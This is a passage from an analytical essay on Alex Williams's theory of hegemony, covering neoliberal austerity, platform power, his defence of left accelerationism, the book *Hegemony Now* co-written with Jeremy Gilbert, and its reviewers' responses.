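Williams regarded austerity as the main new idea in Britain after the crash. In June 2010 George Osborne, the new chancellor, promised that a tough budget would save Britain from the fate of Greece. Ministers compared the nation's finances to a household's, and a crisis that had started in the banks came to be seen as the result of a government living beyond its means. The comparison is bad economics, because a government that cuts spending may reduce its own income, unlike a household. But it was familiar, and it limited politicians' debate to how fast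 to cut, an example of how Gramsci's common sense works. Williams noted that German austerity drew instead on the memory of inflation in the 1920s.

He also thought earlier writers had paid too little attention to the weakness of the opposition. Di Mino reports his judgement that left populists, deliberative democrats and the assemblies of the protest movements all got people involved, but none produced a new common sense. Complexity also helped the defenders, who had learned from Hayek to say that an economy is too complicated for anyone to plan. Modern finance is complicated enough to make that claim feel true and to leave opponents unsure what to attack.

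The remaining part of the explanation is "platform hegemony", Williams's term for power that lies in technical infrastructure and in the lasting design of institutions. He told Eastminster that even with consent "fast collapsing" in the rich countries, neoliberalism could rely on "nearly automatic, deeply embedded infrastructures of managerial bureaucracies, technical protocols, and financial architectures".

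His 2015 essay describes how some of these mechanisms work. A public-sector target works like a thermostat, comparing performance with a set level and then rewarding or punishing the difference. Managers can decide how to hit the target, but someone above them has chosen it. Williams also lists central banks' inflation targets and student debt, which discourages young people from taking risks. These mechanisms work whether or not the people subject to them believe in markets.

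Generative entrenchment explains why hegemony is so hard to remove. Governments rescued the banks in 2008 partly because wages, savings and everyday payments depended on them, so even a minister hostile to bankers would have faced the same problem.

The account is persuasive, but it includes so many causes that it is difficult to tell which of them mattered. Austerity may have been less important than Williams thought. The United States began with a large stimulus in 2009, and its version of the system survived too, which suggests that the institutions mattered more. Also, if people go along with an arrangement only because leaving it would be too difficult, that is lock-in, and calling it hegemony stretches a term that Gramsci used for leadership. Williams could reply that somebody had to lead to build the system. That is true, but it does little to justify the term for a system that continues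 after its leaders have lost the argument.

Williams thought neoliberalism had struggled since 2016, partly because no hegemony is ever secure and partly because of the measures that had rescued it after 2008. In 2019 he expected it to last into the medium term, under pressure from the socialist left and the nationalist right. He thought only long political projects could dismantle it entirely.

### The reply to the charge of vanguardism

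*Strategy without a Strategiser* appeared in the journal *Angelaki* (volume 24, issue 1) on 12 February 2019. In it, Williams used the theory to defend left accelerationism, the programme of the 2013 manifesto. Some critics had called the programme Leninist, or at least dependent on a vanguard, a small disciplined group that leads everyone else. Others had called it utopian, in Marx's pejorative sense of drawing up plans for an ideal society, or said it would hand ready-made solutions to a passive public.

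Williams thought these critics wrongly pictured strategy as a list of steps towards a fixed goal. In a complex society, he argued, nobody can know in advance what an action will do, and people discover the obstacles they face only by acting against them. They therefore have to keep revising their methods and aims together. He called this "experiment and craft", an idea similar to the Greek notion of cunning skill he had praised in 2013.

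He connected it with the philosopher Anthony Laden's theory that reasoning is a kind of conversation whose rules develop as people talk. Williams liked this but thought Laden had overlooked power. Power limits who gets to reason, because people need money and some social confidence to join such a conversation, and the others have to treat them as equals. Reasoning can also change power, as it did in the American civil rights movement. Williams calls this interaction between reasoning and power "strategy".

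Williams again draws his evidence from the neoliberals. In the 1940s and 1950s they disagreed about whether to fight the trade unions. Hayek was hostile, but some German members of the movement thought cooperation might be useful. The hard line won partly because the movement needed money from business leaders, who detested unions. Its ideas were then tried in Pinochet's Chile and in New York during the city's 1975 financial crisis. The people around the Mont Pelerin Society, in think tanks such as the Institute of Economic Affairs and the Adam Smith Institute, shared enough of an outlook to coordinate without central direction or constant contact.

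This is what Williams means by strategy without a strategiser. It is also his fullest answer to Mark Fisher, who had asked in 2008 who the pilot was. Williams now thought a movement could steer itself without a single pilot.

The argument answers the simplest form of the vanguard charge, that the programme needs a central committee. It is a weaker answer to the charge of elitism, as the example of the unions shows. The neoliberals had no single strategist, but their donors' wishes helped settle their position on unions. A network like that can be harder to hold to account than a party, whose members can at least vote out the leader. The manifesto had also defended secrecy and called for a central authority alongside its looser networks, so the critics had some basis in the text.

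Williams has a better answer to the charge of utopianism, because people who expect to change their aims as they learn are not planning an ideal society. The demands in *Inventing the Future* can then serve as a general direction, as the belief in markets did for the neoliberals, who applied it differently in different countries.

His choice of Chile is unfortunate given the charge of imposing solutions. Pinochet was a dictator, and Chileans could not refuse the experiment. A policy can be flexible for the people who run it and still be forced on everybody else. Williams says that a working-class movement would need organisations very different from the neoliberal think tank, and he is surely right. But he does not describe one, and the critics have a case until somebody does.

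### What the complexity terms add

The book's reception was friendly but rather thin. Di Mino called it "a useful and important piece of contemporary political theory" and welcomed the way it tied accelerationism to practical questions of organisation, but most of his review is summary. The praise on the publisher's page is from Jeremy Gilbert, who supervised the thesis. Örsan Şenalp, a more critical reader, wrote in a Facebook comment that Williams was heading in the right direction but had left out Alexander Bogdanov, the Russian revolutionary whose general science of organisation came before Gramsci and systems theory.

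None of them addresses whether the scientific vocabulary explains more than Gramsci's own. Kreps had warned in his chapter that social theorists who borrow from the sciences do so "with mixed results", which is also true here.

Metastability adds the least. Gramsci already wrote of an "unstable equilibrium", and while a physicist can say at what temperature water will freeze, nobody has a comparable measure for a historic bloc. Emergence is a useful warning against treating hegemony as a conspiracy, but careful readers of Gramsci hardly needed it. Williams told Eastminster that Gramsci in places sounded as though he was reaching for the same ideas. If so, Gramsci's ideas were easy to put into the terms of complexity theory, but doing so could add only a limited amount to them.

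Self-organisation is more useful, because it lets Williams take Hayek's best argument seriously and still ask who set the conditions in which a market organises itself. Generative entrenchment is the most useful, because it offers a reason why some institutions outlive their popularity. Researchers could also test its implication that an arrangement should be harder to remove when more depends on it.

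In *Hegemony and Wage Labour in the UK*, a doctoral thesis from Brighton, Will Stronge (2020) considers hegemony in the abstract "more or less impossible, or incoherent" as a concept, and thinks scholars can study it only in particular situations. He was not responding to Williams, whose book came out when the thesis was nearly finished, but his doubt applies to the book because Williams set out to write a general theory of hegemony. Williams's chapter on neoliberalism is more convincing than the abstract scheme it applies, which gives Stronge's view some support.

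Stronge also complains that theorists of hegemony have neglected wage labour, the fact that most people must sell their time to live. Wage labour would be a good test of generative entrenchment, because mortgages, pensions and school hours are all arranged on the assumption that adults have jobs. It is also the institution that Williams and Srnicek most wanted people to be able to do without.

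## Hegemony Now and the writing on digital platforms

Williams wrote *Hegemony Now* (2022) with Jeremy Gilbert, his former doctoral supervisor. His 2019 book was mostly about how a form of rule lasts, while *Hegemony Now* is also about who rules. Williams and Gilbert argue that finance and the large technology companies now lead society together, and that everyone else has had to adjust to them.

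### How finance and technology came to lead

Gilbert and Williams begin with the end of the post-war settlement, and treat 1968 as the most intense phase of a longer conflict. Finance regained its lead within the capitalist class in the 1980s and 1990s. A synopsis on the bookseller's site Boffins Books attributes much of this to digital technology, and adds that Apple, Facebook and Google have since built virtual monopolies. In *Jeremy Gilbert and Alex Williams, ‘Hegemony Now’*, a review for *Theory, Culture & Society*, Claudia Firth explains that the interests of finance and technology converged until each sector strengthened the other. For example, venture capital finances new technology companies, and digital technology makes money easier to move.

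Leadership in Gramsci's sense takes more than wealth, since oil companies are wealthy but do not have it. Gilbert discussed on the podcast Politics Theory Other (PTO) why technology and finance lead the economy in a way that the energy industry does not. Gilbert and Williams (2022) suggest one reason in *The power of the platform*, an article for the *New Statesman*. They write that all of the hundred largest companies, including banks, retailers and property developers, have adopted platform technologies that changed how they do business.

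By that measure, there is still a strong case for putting oil first. Nearly every company depends on it, and Williams himself gives the car as one example of a technology that became indispensable. A better reason for putting the technology companies first is that people now talk, shop and follow the news through them, so their owners can affect what people regard as normal.

Mike Phipps's review for the website Labour Hub, *What Is To Be Done?* (2022), highlights the cultural part of the history. Gilbert and Williams connect neoliberalism with reality television and with commercial hip-hop, whose star performers and competitive outlook displaced the themes of community and solidarity in earlier black music. They also argue that inequality was already eroding neoliberalism's legitimacy in the 1990s, and that Bill Clinton, Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder brought in new allies by adding social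 liberalisation to its economic policies. Phipps agrees only "up to a point", because Blair also treated asylum seekers harshly and cut back civil liberties.

### Interests, and the case of Brexit

If a leading group has to win the support of other groups, a theory of leadership has to explain what those groups stand to gain. Marxists used to point to material interests, which they derived from a group's position in the economy. From the 1970s many left-wing theorists gave up this idea, partly because class could not explain the new social movements, and wrote about values, identity and recognition instead.

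Gilbert and Williams want to keep the concept of interests but define it more broadly. In a passage quoted in the Morning Star, they call the contrast between interests and identity "artificial". By their definition, someone who gains respect, a secure sense of identity or a government that shares their values has realised an interest, just like someone who gets a pay rise.

Their clearest definition of interests is in *Alternative Horizons*, a short 2025 article in New Left Review that restates the book's theory. They define interests as "bundles of capacities that members of social groups could realise under certain circumstances". Tenants, for instance, have an interest in being able to stay in their homes, whether or not anyone is campaigning for it. Each interest has a "horizon of realisability". Some are achievable within the present political system, while others would need a much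 larger change in society. An interest becomes a demand when a movement fights for it. Since people have many interests, some of them in conflict, which ones they pursue depends largely on which future looks possible.

The book applies this to Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Carl Rowlands, in Social Europe's *Socialist hegemony* (2024), reports that Gilbert and Williams emphasise older, middle-class asset owners more than the working-class areas that narrowly voted Leave. Age was the biggest divide between the two sides. The same coalition had given the Conservatives their surprise majority in 2015.

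The theory fits these voters well, because Gilbert and Williams define conservatism as the defence of capacities that people already have. They also use the theory to explain why some workers voted for an outcome that would harm them. The 2025 article argues more generally that workers may support a racist politician who promises to protect their position in the labour market if no project that would benefit all workers seems realistic. These workers are pursuing a real but narrow and short-term interest. This explanation is more respectful than saying that the voters were fooled, and it gives the left a way to respond.

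The theory is also rather easy to apply after the event. If Remain had won, one could have said the same workers had followed their interest in steady jobs and trade. The theory would explain more if it could predict which of several conflicting interests people will act on.

"Alternative Horizons" was a reply to the sociologist Dylan Riley, who had argued that Marxists were again treating material interests as an abstraction with power over living people. Riley thought it made sense to say that a nineteenth-century German steelworker had an interest in socialism, but not that a thirteenth-century English serf did, because only the steelworker could have reached it. Gilbert and Williams replaced this yes-or-no test with a spectrum. They also defended utopian politics and art, because both can widen people's sense of what is possible.

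Nate Holdren liked Gilbert and Williams's account of capacities but wanted to drop the word "interest". In *Thoughts on Riley; Gilbert and Williams* (Open Mode, 2025), he argued that calling something a group's interest only means judging that it would be good for them, which does not explain what they do. He also asked Riley exactly when a world without leaded petrol had become realisable, a problem he thought Gilbert and Williams had escaped. That is doubtful, because a horizon of realisability is hard to use unless someone can say roughly how far away it is. His first point is also a problem for the book, since Gilbert and Williams want to use interests to explain political behaviour.

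### Why dissatisfied people comply

Gilbert and Williams also argue that people who dislike neoliberalism keep it going because consent can be passive. Large numbers of people can disagree with the prevailing common sense and still behave as though they believed it. Firth says many readers will recognise themselves in this, since they network, promote themselves as a brand and act like entrepreneurs to get on, without believing in any of it.

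Part of the explanation is a bargain in which people lost power as workers and citizens and gained it as consumers. In the British version, which Social Europe traces to Thatcher, access to goods made up for the loss of democracy at work. Debt then helped people keep buying.

Debt and insecure work also discourage resistance. People anxious about their jobs look for private ways to survive and have less time to organise, and those who owe money find it harder to imagine living differently. Gilbert had published an article, "Disaffected Consent", in 2015, so this part of the argument may have started with him.

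"Consent" is too mild a word for the pressure of debt and insecure work. It fits the consumer bargain better, and that explanation can be tested, because support for the system should fall when people can no longer afford what they were promised.

### How a platform shapes what people do

Williams had worked out his view of platforms in a 2015 article for a special issue of *New Formations* that Gilbert co-edited. He started from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought that the methods of power had changed since the industrial age. Schools, factories and prisons used to mould people inside closed buildings with fixed timetables. In what Deleuze called a control society, methods such as continuous assessment and electronic tracking keep adjusting people's behaviour wherever they go.

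Williams thought this described only half of what was happening, because it presented control as purely restrictive. Platforms also let people do things they could not do before. "Restriction is but the flipside of enablement", he wrote. A social network's code and user agreement limit what people can post, but within those limits users do many things the company did not plan. The company can then see what is popular and build new services around it.

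His example was Twitter, which in 2015 limited messages to 140 characters and had a rigid system for arranging replies. Williams thought these features helped produce the site's waves of outrage. The design made a short, furious reply easier to write than a careful one.

Whoever sets a performance target knows what result they want, but a platform's owner can profit without specifying one. In Williams's view, the owner wants people to depend on the platform, whatever they use it for.

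Much of Williams's evidence came from business strategists, above all Annabelle Gawer. They advised companies to solve a problem shared by a whole industry, make it expensive for customers to leave, and keep a reputation as a neutral broker. To beat a rival platform, a company should cut prices, add features and recruit firms that have not yet committed to either platform, as Google did with Android against Apple. Their advice is good evidence that companies seek such power deliberately, but weaker evidence that they get it, since strategists tend to write about companies that succeeded.

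By 2022 Gilbert and Williams were using a simpler definition of a platform, as any system that other systems depend on as infrastructure. They describe how Facebook became the place where people arranged dinner parties and built political campaigns. Its usefulness then depended on its monopoly, because nobody wants to post the same invitation on several sites and still miss one person. *Hegemony Now* extends the term to the financial and energy systems, education and state bureaucracies, and describes Amazon as the infrastructure of everyday commerce.

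The definition is probably too broad because it leaves out ownership, which is what Gilbert and Williams most want to change. In 2015 Williams suggested that money and even human language might count as platforms. But nobody owns English, and nobody can change its rules overnight or charge people for using it.

They also give two rather different accounts of manipulation. In the *New Statesman*, they compare apps to slot machines and say that designers have studied the neurology of gambling addiction. According to Social Europe, they argue in the book that platforms have not created a radically new manipulation of behaviour and that capitalism is still the underlying force. These accounts are compatible if platforms use new techniques for an old motive. In that case, a change of ownership could remove much of the harm.

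### A Green New Deal before the platforms

This is why Gilbert and Williams defend digital technology while attacking the companies that run it. They write that Jeremy Corbyn's 2015 campaign for the Labour leadership owed more to Facebook than to the size of his rallies, and that Bernie Sanders could not have become so popular in the United States through broadcasting alone. They conclude that the democratic potential of platforms "was never a myth". Their examples show that outsiders can use platforms to reach people, but the radical right has done so too, which makes this potential less reliably democratic than they would like.

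Williams and Gilbert see little public benefit in Alphabet owning YouTube or Facebook owning Instagram, and want some new law against monopolies. But they doubt that individual platforms should be broken up, because much of a platform's value to users comes from having everyone in one place. They prefer public ownership or independent cooperatives, which would require coordinated laws in the United States and much of Europe, along with organised users and technology workers. Firth reports that in the book they suggest a viral campaign or a worldwide boycott, but do not expect either soon.

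They would put a Green New Deal first, meaning a large public programme to replace fossil fuels and reduce inequality. They argue that the left should confront fossil-fuel companies before Alphabet because those companies threaten life itself. A Green New Deal could also unite a very broad coalition, since nearly everyone has a long-term interest in a livable planet. They want the project to be both socialist and populist, meaning it should join popular demands together and tell a convincing story about recent events. They warn that unless it is also democratic, a global class of technocrats led by Silicon Valley may manage the move away from carbon for its own benefit.

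Putting oil first is sensible on climate grounds, but Williams's own idea of generative entrenchment is a reason not to wait, since public ownership of the platforms should become harder as more people depend on them. Gilbert and Williams do say that efforts to limit the technology companies' power should begin at once, but not how much the left could achieve before it has dealt with oil.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

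Phipps found some of the strategy abstract, and said the book admits this, but he thought its general emphasis "cannot be faulted". He recalled that Labour did well in 2017 when it presented radical policies as common sense and austerity as dogma.

Firth valued the analysis of power much more than the strategy. Gilbert and Williams criticise the left for relying only on elections, and say that parties, assemblies and local groups all have a role. Yet in her view they still leave most of the work to the national party. She pointed out that they had overlooked the city-based movements that emerged in Europe after 2011, some of which had successfully challenged Uber and Airbnb.

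She was also surprised that they never mention Occupy. Its slogan "we are the 99%" had made it acceptable to say in public that capitalism was not working, and many of its activists later helped to build Momentum and The World Transformed, two Labour left organisations that the book discusses at length. This is the best criticism of the book. Williams had long thought such protests lacked a strategy, and he may have been right, but a theory that treats common sense as part of power should account for protests that change it.

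Reviewers disagreed about how radical the book is. Social Europe describes its recommendations as "pluralist, even leaning towards liberalism". The Morning Star reviewer placed its broad coalition in the tradition of Gramsci's united front, which he saw as a development of Lenin's and Trotsky's strategy rather than a retreat into reform. Social Europe's description is closer, because Gilbert and Williams depart from Lenin in hoping to find Silicon Valley companies that would join a democratic settlement under enough pressure.

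Gilbert and Williams's optimism about the British left soon became outdated. They had written that it was larger and livelier than at any time since the late 1980s, and Phipps called this "sound" in September 2022. By April 2024, Rowlands described the organised left as weak and still mourning Corbyn's movement. When Gilbert and Williams restated their theory in 2025, they responded to Riley but not to these reviews.

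### The 2026 interview and AI

The website Typesetter interviewed Williams in April 2026 for the Chinese edition of *Inventing the Future*. In the introduction to *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed* (2026), Typesetter mentions the rapid advance of AI in the decade since the book appeared and asks what the book's ideas about work might mean for Chinese-speaking readers. Williams's current research includes the "AI Ideologies" project at UEA, but his two articles with Gilbert (2022 and 2025) give no view on AI risk or governance.
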